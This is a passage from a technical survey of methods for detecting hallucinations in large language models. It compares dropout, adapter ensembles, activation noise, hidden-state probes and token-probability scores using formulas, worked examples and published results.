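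The ranking reversed for inputs the models were not built for. When the English-to-German models received German text, they copied it to the output with high confidence. Total entropy was therefore lower on these inputs than on normal English ones, and its AUROC for detecting them was 0.41, worse than guessing. The measures of disagreement did better, with 0.76 for mutual information and 0.89 for the best version of reverse mutual information. This suggests that hallucination detection should use disagreement alongside total entropy, to catch questions that a model is not equipped to answer but answers confidently.

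### Language models trained without dropout

Pesaranghader and Li compare open and closed models and list Monte Carlo dropout first among the advantages of open weights, calling it "computationally efficient and straightforward to implement without retraining". That is true of a network trained with dropout, but most large language models are not trained that way.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline of dropout in language models in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Early work on dropout switched off half the units, and BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, used a rate of 10%. The paper on the first LLaMA models reports no dropout. Dropout is meant to stop a network from memorizing examples it sees repeatedly, but developers now usually train on each text only once. To test whether dropout still helps then, Liu, Bauer and Manning trained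 BERT and two sizes of the Pythia model, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, so developers have little reason to bring it back.

The evidence on specific models is clearest for the Llama family, which has no dropout layers according to *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025). Neither paper covers the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families model by model, so users of those models have to check for themselves. A dropout rate of zero in a model's configuration file shows only that the released version runs without dropout by default. Users need the developer's technical report to find the rate used during training.

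Researchers can still add dropout to a model trained without it, but Gal and Ghahramani's proof no longer applies. The model's units have not learned to work when others are missing, so the spread of the outputs measures how the model reacts to damage, not which weights the data support. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tried this by switching off a random 1% of outputs in the upper layers. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. They did not report how well the resulting spread detected wrong answers.

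Someone who fine-tunes a model can use dropout during fine-tuning and keep it on at inference. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) used this method as a baseline in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, and a small ensemble did better. The dropout method also requires the training that Pesaranghader and Li describe as unnecessary.

Uncertainty scores from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks need calibration, although Pesaranghader and Li claim that these methods need none because they estimate uncertainty directly. A variance of 0.04 or a mutual information of 0.20 is not a probability that an answer is false, so a detector needs labeled answers to determine which value should trigger a warning.

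### Ensembles of adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes ensembles of large models affordable. It leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction:

$$W_m = W + \alpha B_m A_m$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $A_m$ and $B_m$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. A set of such corrections for a model is called an adapter. The ensemble members share the original weights, but each has its own adapter, with different random starting values in $A_m$.

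Wang and colleagues built ensembles of five adapters for LLaMA-13B and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. They also did better than both Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles that varied only the last layer.

These results concern calibration, not the detection of individual hallucinations. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) computed entropy measures for adapter ensembles of Mistral-7B, again on multiple-choice questions. They used these measures mainly to judge how hard each set of questions was for the model.

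Adapter ensembles have a weakness in detecting factual errors because all members start from the same pretrained weights, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can reduce their diversity. A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, so every member shares any gap or mistake from that stage. The members differ mainly in what they learned from the fine-tuning examples.

Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, tested an even smaller kind of ensemble on hallucinations. Their method, based on an earlier technique called BatchEnsemble, multiplies each entry of a shared matrix $U$ by a factor specific to the member:

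$$W_m = U \odot (r_m s_m^{\top})$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $r_m$ and $s_m$ are vectors. For the matrix above, each member adds only 8,192 numbers, so four members increase its size by 0.2%. The factors have to start near 1, because factors near 0 erase what the model has learned and make it produce nonsense. Arteaga and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with one LoRA adapter, merged the adapter into $U$ and used four members. A small classifier then used the total entropy and the average member entropy, each taken both at the first token and as an average over the answer, to label each answer as hallucinated or not.

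| Method | Accuracy on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated sampling from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% |

The classifier's 97.8% in the first column is weak evidence that it can detect hallucinations. The test used passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with questions that the passages do not answer. Arteaga and colleagues counted any response other than "I don't know" as a faithfulness error, so a program that compared the response with those three words would have scored 100% without access to the model. The classifier's score shows that the entropies distinguish refusals from answers, but not whether they distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

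The second column is a fairer test because it uses multiple-choice questions, from the broad knowledge test MMLU, and you can't tell from the text of a multiple-choice answer whether it is wrong. BatchEnsemble did no better than repeated sampling, and the 1.6-point gap could easily be chance with about 1,000 test answers. The LoRA ensemble had the highest detection score but the least accurate answers: it was right on 44.6% of the questions, compared with 56.7% for BatchEnsemble and 56.3% for a single model. Labeling all its answers hallucinations would therefore have been correct about 55% of the time. Arteaga and colleagues attribute its poor answers to the strong regularization they used, so a better-tuned LoRA ensemble might answer more accurately.

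The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of mutual information. Arteaga and colleagues tried it as an additional input to the classifier and dropped it because accuracy fell. Mutual information is the difference between two inputs the classifier already had, so it could not have added new information. The researchers also suspected that their ensemble members were too similar to give a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

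### Noise in the activations

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues use a method that requires no training. They add small random numbers to the activations, the values a network computes as it processes text. In most layers of a transformer, adding a constant to an activation has nearly the same effect as changing the layer's bias, one of its parameters. Each new set of random numbers therefore acts as a slightly different model.

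For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the detector draws a random vector of numbers between 0 and 0.07 and adds it to the output of the per-token step in each layer from layer 20 on. The vector stays the same while the model writes an answer at a temperature of 0.5. The detector repeats this with new vectors until it has ten answers, then computes how spread out the final answers are. Using the same vector in every layer matters because independent noise can partly cancel out from one layer to the next.

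The table gives the AUROC without and with noise on three question sets. GSM8K contains school math problems, and TriviaQA trivia questions with free-form answers. A question counts as hallucinated if the most frequent of the ten answers is wrong.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
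| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise never made detection worse, but it helped least on TriviaQA, the dataset most relevant to factual errors, where the gains ranged from 0 to 0.019. The gains were larger on GSM8K, where the errors are mistakes in multi-step calculations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effects of noise can accumulate over those steps.

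The choice of measure mattered more than adding noise. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, an entropy computed from token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.793 without noise. Semantic entropy reached 0.757 without noise and 0.772 with it. None of the other four measures reached 0.793, even with noise.

The method needs no training, but the strength of the noise has to be tuned. Liu and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and set of questions, using validation data. When they tuned it only once for Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.765 to 0.799, compared with 0.827 when they tuned it for GSM8K specifically. On a new kind of question, the gain will probably be closer to the smaller one.

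These experiments do not show which substitute is best. Liu and colleagues compared noise with ordinary sampling but not with adapter ensembles, and Arteaga and colleagues did not test noise at the time of answering. The two studies also used different questions and measures of success, and the largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters.

### Memory and computation

The storage figures below are for a five-member ensemble of LLaMA-13B, calculated from the sizes Wang and colleagues give of 25 GB for the model and 30 MB for an adapter.

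| Method | Preparation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | five full training runs | 125 GB |
| LoRA ensemble | five fine-tuning runs | 25.2 GB |
| BatchEnsemble | one fine-tuning run | just over 25 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one training run with dropout | 25 GB |
| Noise in activations | tuning on labeled answers | 25 GB |

The substitutes save storage but not computation, because every method in the table still needs five passes through the network for each token. BatchEnsemble and noise injection can run all members in parallel on one GPU, which saves time if the GPU has enough capacity. Arteaga and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single Nvidia A40, and Liu and colleagues noticed no delay from adding noise compared with drawing the same number of answers without it.

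Long prompts further increase the computation an ensemble needs. Repeated sampling from one model can process the prompt once and reuse the result, but ensemble members generally can't share that work because their hidden states for the prompt differ. With a 10,000-token prompt and 200-token answers, five samples from one model require processing about 11,000 tokens, while five ensemble members require 51,000. Ensembles run faster if the members only compute the probability of each token in an existing answer (teacher forcing), because a transformer can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one.

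Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles apply to large language models mainly in theory, and that BatchEnsemble is the practical option. The table supports their conclusion on storage, but the MMLU results do not show that BatchEnsemble finds more factual errors than repeated sampling.

### Why sampling through an API is different

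Ten answers sampled from an API all come from the same weights, unlike ten answers from an ensemble. The only random step is the choice of the next token, so, as Moore and colleagues note, the frequencies of repeated answers converge to the model's own output probabilities. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.55, about 550 of a thousand sampled answers will be "true". Estimating the probability this way takes more computation than reading it directly, and it gives no information about whether another training run would have produced 0.9. In the entropy formula, a single model sampled at any temperature counts as one ensemble member, so the mutual information is zero by construction.

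The two kinds of variation still overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of answers to the GSM8K questions once with noise alone and once with temperature alone, and the two measurements had a correlation of 0.58. Many of the questions that get conflicting answers when the weights are altered therefore also get them under ordinary sampling.

Customers of a closed model have a few partial substitutes. They could fine-tune GPT-4.1 several times and compare the resulting models, but they would pay for every run, and the models would share their pretrained weights, as in a LoRA ensemble. They could also compare models from different vendors, which differ far more in their weights but also in their training data and everything else.

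Liu and colleagues also varied the prompt by putting worked examples before each question and shuffling their order between samples, which anyone can do through an API. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling alone raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, almost as much as adding noise, which raised it to 0.785. Both together raised it to 0.792. On GSM8K, shuffling did not help, while noise added 0.06. For factual recall on this model, a customer without access to the weights could therefore have had most of the benefit of noise by shuffling the examples.

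## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe uses hidden states that the model already computes as it writes, so it needs only one pass through the network per token, while ensembles and noise injection need several. But someone has to train the probe first, usually on answers already marked right or wrong. Like the ensemble methods, a probe requires access to the model's weights.

### How researchers build a probe

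Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, follow the usual procedure. They start with questions that have known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and let the model answer at any length. They compare each answer with the reference, mark it right or wrong, and leave out refusals. For every answer they save one hidden state, from a chosen layer and a chosen token. They then fit a linear classifier that turns this vector into a probability:

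$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability of a hallucination. If a hidden state had only three numbers, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8, and the weights were 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, with $b = -0.1$, the weighted sum would be 0.6. Adding $b$ would give 0.5, and $p$ would be 0.62.

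Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimize the average cross-entropy over the labeled answers:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(y, p) = -\bigl[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.47 if the answer was a hallucination and 0.97 if it was correct. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe for that model has 4,097 parameters. Applying the probe to a token takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

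The choice of token has a large effect on detection. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the "exact answer token", the last token of the part that makes the answer right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that part is "Hartford". The table gives AUROC values for two models on trivia and math questions. The last row uses only the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, without a probe.

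| Signal | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A probe at the end of the answer did worse than the lowest logit in two of the four columns, so placing a probe badly can cancel the advantage of weight access. Finding the exact answer token also takes an extra step. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to extract it from each response.

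### SAPLMA

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a classifier trained on some topics could recognize false statements about another. They assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their method, SAPLMA, feeds each statement to a language model and passes the last token's hidden state to a small neural network with three hidden layers, which is slightly more complex than a linear probe.

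SAPLMA correctly classified an average of 71% of statements on the topic left out of training with OPT-6.7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and 83% with Llama-2-7B. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. The Llama results ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. OPT answered correctly only 54% of the time when asked directly whether a statement was true, with a few labeled examples in the prompt.

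The hidden states also helped when sentence probability was misleading. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", because sentence probability depends on length and on how common the words are. SAPLMA gave the first sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62.

These statements came from tables, though, and the model only read them. Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. SAPLMA's best AUROC on them was 0.76, but its accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was only 64%, because it classified most sentences as true. Raising the cutoff to about 0.88, chosen using a labeled subset of the sentences, brought accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4 labeled 84% of the 245 sentences correctly from the text alone, so for a small model's errors, a more knowledgeable judge was more useful than a probe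 with access to the weights.

There is no reliable rule for choosing the layer in advance. Of the five layers tested, the 16th of 32 worked best for Llama-2-7B and the 20th for OPT, but the 28th worked best on the sentences OPT had written. Researchers therefore usually try several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out data. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses SAPLMA this way. It applies the classifier to a question joined with each of four possible answers and selects the answer with the highest truth score.

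### PRISM and the direction of truth

A simpler way to find a signal for truth is to average the hidden states of true statements and subtract the average for false ones:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{i=1}^{N^{+}} \mathbf{v}_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N^{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N^{-}} \mathbf{v}_i^{-}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{v}_i^{+}$ come from the $N^{+}$ true statements and $\mathbf{v}_i^{-}$ from the $N^{-}$ false ones. The result, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, is a direction in the space of hidden states. If truth had the same direction for every topic, a probe trained on statements about cities would work on statements about inventions without new labels.

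In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ for each of SAPLMA's six topics in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average over all pairs of topics was 0.46, and the value for cities and inventions was 0.25.

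PRISM puts the statement inside a prompt that asks whether it is correct, and takes the hidden state at the end of that prompt. With a simple question, the average similarity rose to 0.79, and the value for cities and inventions rose to 0.85. PRISM chooses among several wordings by measuring what share of the variation in the hidden states lies along $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. This share averaged 7% without a prompt and 15% with the best of ten wordings that GPT-4o suggested.

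PRISM loses part of a probe's speed advantage because the model has to process the finished statement again inside the new prompt. The prompt may also change what the probe measures. Zhang and colleagues took the hidden state from the last layer, where the model is about to predict a word such as "yes" or "no", so some of the shared direction may come from the model's upcoming answer about the statement. That answer can still be useful, but a probe that relies on it will miss errors that the model would label as correct.

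### Training without truth labels

Checking thousands of answers takes a lot of labor, and a probe works only on the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Three methods are meant to avoid most of the checking.

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MIND, a method that uses Wikipedia to label its training data. A program cuts an article off just before a name or other entity and has the model continue. It labels the continuation correct if it starts with the entity from the article, and a hallucination if the entity appears nowhere in the continuation's first sentence. A small neural network then learns to predict the label from the last token's hidden state in the last layer. In a preliminary test with the chat version of Llama-2-13B, a classifier using this hidden state correctly classified 71% of 5,000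 continuations.

These labels take little effort to produce, but they are crude. If an article says that a chemist was born in Vienna and the model writes that she was born in 1920, the program labels the continuation a hallucination even though it may be true. MIND therefore learns partly to recognize when text departs from a particular Wikipedia article.

Su and colleagues also built HELM, a test set of sentences from six open-weight models, labeled by human annotators. SAPLMA did poorly on it, with sentence-level scores, reported as area under the curve, between 0.30 and 0.70. It scored below 0.5 on both Llama-2 chat models. On the 13B chat model, nearly every other baseline also scored below 0.5, including methods based on token probabilities, so the low scores are weak evidence against SAPLMA in particular.

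Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict a measure of the model's uncertainty instead of whether its answer is true. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each training question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and computed the semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high and low entropy at the cutoff that made entropy as similar as possible within each group. They then trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single, separately generated answer. Only training requires repeated sampling, and the trained probe needs just one answer. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted entropy almost as well, and it needs only the question.

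On question sets like those used in training, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on truth labels, with average AUROC differences from −0.02 to 0.03 across models. On a question set left out of training, the semantic entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly still did better than either probe, but took about ten times as much computation.

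Kossen and colleagues propose two explanations for the better transfer. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so the hidden states may represent it more clearly than they represent an external fact. A probe trained on truth labels may also learn which subjects the model usually gets wrong, and that does not help with other subjects.

HaloScope works with a collection of ordinary answers that nobody has checked. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, assume that most of these answers are true and that the false ones lie unusually far from the center in a few directions. They subtract the average hidden state from each answer's hidden state $\mathbf{f}_i$ and use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the $k$ directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ with the most variation. Each answer gets the score

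$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle^2$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures the variation along direction $j$. Suppose there is one direction, (0.6, 0.8), with $\sigma_1 = 1$. An answer at (2, 1) scores $(1.2 + 0.8)^2 = 4$, while one at (0.5, −0.5) scores $(0.3 - 0.4)^2 = 0.01$. HaloScope treats answers above a cutoff as hallucinations and the rest as true, then trains a classifier on these provisional labels.

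With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810, and semantic entropy reached 0.622. On TriviaQA, HaloScope's advantage was much smaller, at 0.774 against 0.760 for a simple measure of how similar repeated answers are in wording. HaloScope still needs some labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 labelled validation questions to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cutoff. Its central assumption is least plausible when a weak model is given hard questions and most of its answers are false.

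### EigenScore

EigenScore uses hidden states without training a classifier at all. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample $K$ answers to a question, normally ten, and take the hidden state of each answer's last token in the middle layer. If the answers mean the same thing, these vectors should be similar. The method puts them in the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ and computes their covariance:

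$$\mathbf{\Sigma} = \mathbf{Z}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\,\mathbf{Z}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\mathbf{\Sigma} + \alpha\mathbf{I}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The matrix $\mathbf{J}$ centers each vector by subtracting the average of its entries. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much the vectors spread out in different directions, and $\alpha = 0.001$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

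When two answers have centered vectors of length 1, identical vectors give eigenvalues of 2.001 and 0.001 and a score of −3.11. Perpendicular vectors give two eigenvalues of 1.001 and a score of about 0, and vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 give a score of −0.14. A higher score means the answers differ more, so a hallucination is more likely. Unlike semantic entropy, EigenScore does not need a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing, and it can reflect partial similarity.

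Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer, and with the similarity of wording across repeated answers. The table gives the AUROC for the original LLaMA-7B. CoQA and SQuAD questions come with a passage, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory.

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
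|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore's advantage disappeared on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two long. Perplexity, which is computed from a single answer, did slightly better there.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers test the method. On TruthfulQA, Chen and colleagues put between 5 and 50 example questions in the prompt and reported 77% to 81% accuracy. Du and colleagues used a different model and no examples, and found an AUROC of 0.519, barely above guessing. These results illustrate Belikova and Rykov's argument that a detection score reflects both the detector and the benchmark.

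EigenScore can miss a hallucination that the model repeats consistently, because ten repetitions of the same false answer produce a low score. Chen and colleagues try to reduce these consistent hallucinations by capping extreme activations in the next-to-last layer while the model answers. The caps cut off the highest and lowest 0.2% of each unit's values over 3,000 recent tokens. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. A related method, LLM-Check, avoids repeated sampling by computing the covariance over the tokens of a single response, according to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025).

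### Fabricated names and dates in long answers

The probes described so far give one score to a whole answer or statement. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, most of them correct, and a single score doesn't show the user which are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model generates it. They concentrated on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

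The labeled data came from long answers that models wrote to thousands of prompts about science, law, famous people and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The last two groups counted as hallucinations, so some obscure but true details probably got the wrong label. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test with errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

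A false entity often has only one false token. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the final "02". The training objective therefore combines a penalty for every token with one for the highest-scoring token in each entity:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\Bigl(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $i$ runs over all tokens and $s$ over the entities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the most informative token in each entity.

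Obeso and colleagues trained two probes, both using a layer 95% of the way through the network. One is a plain linear probe, and the other adds LoRA adapters, trained in the earlier layers to make the hidden states more useful for detection. They trained both on answers to LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but not on HealthBench or MATH. LongFact contains prompts for long factual answers, HealthBench contains medical prompts, and MATH contains competition math problems. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

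| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Linear probes outperformed uncertainty scores most on long answers, by at least 0.15. On short answers, they did not always do better. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the linear probe scored 0.918 and token entropy scored 0.938. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones, so the expensive labels for long answers are worth having.

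Even the best probe makes many mistakes. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the fabricated ones in LongFact answers. At those rates, in a text with 80 supported and 20 fabricated entities, it would flag about 14 of the fabricated entities and 8 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested a probe on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using it to stop Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score got too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of its attempts were right. A strict cutoff raised that share, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production.

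Another drawback of the LoRA version is that its adapters change the text the generator writes, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities limits this change. With the penalty, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact with almost no change in the model's output probabilities.

An entity probe can also miss errors in which every name is real but the relationship is wrong, such as when a sentence credits one real scientist with another's discovery. The probes catch some of these errors because the labels sometimes covered longer phrases, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the probes for this purpose.

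Other researchers have changed the classifier or the unit it scores. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that a linear probe misses more complex patterns in the hidden states. Han, Band and colleagues report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that probes using one long answer perform about as well as methods that sample many answers.

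### Truth, uncertainty or difficulty

A high AUROC does not show what a probe detects. Wrong answers often coincide with model uncertainty and hard questions, so a probe could detect any of the three and still separate right answers from wrong ones.

The difficulty of the question accounts for part of the signal. The probe from Orgad and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA when applied at the end of the question, before Mistral 7B began its answer. A score at that point cannot depend on which answer the model goes on to give. The format of the question can also be enough to produce a high score. Kossen and colleagues got suspiciously high scores for predicting semantic entropy on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from Llama-2-7B's early layers. Many BioASQ questions allow only "yes" or "no", which limits how much the answers can vary, so the probe probably just learned to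 recognize such questions.

But question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's success. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Difficulty can't distinguish between answers to the same question, yet choosing by probe score raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of TriviaQA error, including questions to which the model usually gave a wrong answer. Choosing the most common answer would fail on those questions. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether a specific answer is right, beyond how often the model gives it.

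Probes trained on hidden states detect uncertainty better than confident mistakes. Orgad and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by the pattern of the model's 30 answers to each, then trained probes to recognize each pattern from one answer. For questions that drew more than ten different answers, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 across four models. For questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, it was only between 0.59 and 0.67. Access to the weights therefore helps detect more high-confidence hallucinations, but not all of them.

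If probes detect a general signal for truth, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten datasets, covering factual recall, common-sense reasoning, math and the sentiment of film reviews. Most AUROC values were above 0.5, but the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, a baseline that needs no training, did about as well or better in most cases. Probes beat that baseline mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal. In real use, a probe with a reversed signal would flag correct answers as errors.

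Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models have several task-specific signals for truth instead of one universal signal. The weak similarity between topics, which PRISM was designed to correct, fits this view. Zhang and colleagues also cite Bürger and colleagues, who found that even a statement and its negation had different truth directions.

By contrast, Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on factual answers still detected wrong solutions on MATH. The two findings are partly consistent. Orgad and colleagues also saw unexplained transfer from TriviaQA to math, and the entity probes' training data included TriviaQA. Those probes also had about 25,000 varied training samples, which may favor signals that many tasks share. Also, for Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.845 on MATH, no better than semantic entropy at 0.852. Anyone who wants to use a probe on a new task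 should first label some answers from that task and compare the probe with a simple probability score.

### Features for known entities

Interpretability research, which studies how a network produces its output, describes one such signal more directly. Two 2025 studies cited by Obeso and colleagues, one by Ferrando and colleagues and the other by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, found "features", or directions in the space of a model's activations, that correspond to whether the model has information about an entity. These features also help determine whether the model answers or declines.

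Some hallucinations may start when a familiar name activates a known-entity feature but the model has learned little else about the person, so it attempts an answer and makes up the details. The feature therefore doesn't show whether an answer is correct. It could be active for a famous physicist while the model gives the wrong year of birth.

The Anthropic study examined Claude, a closed-weight model. Anthropic could trace these features because it has the weights, but outside researchers could not repeat the work through the API.

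## Token probabilities and entropy

Probes need hidden states, but some APIs return token probabilities even for closed-weight models. Computing a score from these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces them along with the answer. However, a low probability can have many causes besides a false claim.

### Four simple scores

For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with probabilities $p_{t,i}$ at position $t$, the token entropy is

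$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_{t,i}\ln p_{t,i}$$

In the Bank of Canada example, "raise", "cut" and "hold" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals 0.90 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the same entropy is 1.30 bits, so a cutoff from one paper may not fit scores from another that uses a different base.

The other three scores use only the probabilities $p_t$ of the $n$ tokens in the answer. They are the mean log-probability, the perplexity and the minimum token probability:

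$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t, \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{-\bar{\ell}}, \qquad p_{\min} = \min_t p_t$$

If the three tokens in "raise interest rates" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.99, their mean log-probability is −0.19, their perplexity is 1.21 and their minimum probability is 0.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing from at each step. It ranks answers in the same order as the mean log-probability, so using both does not improve a detector.

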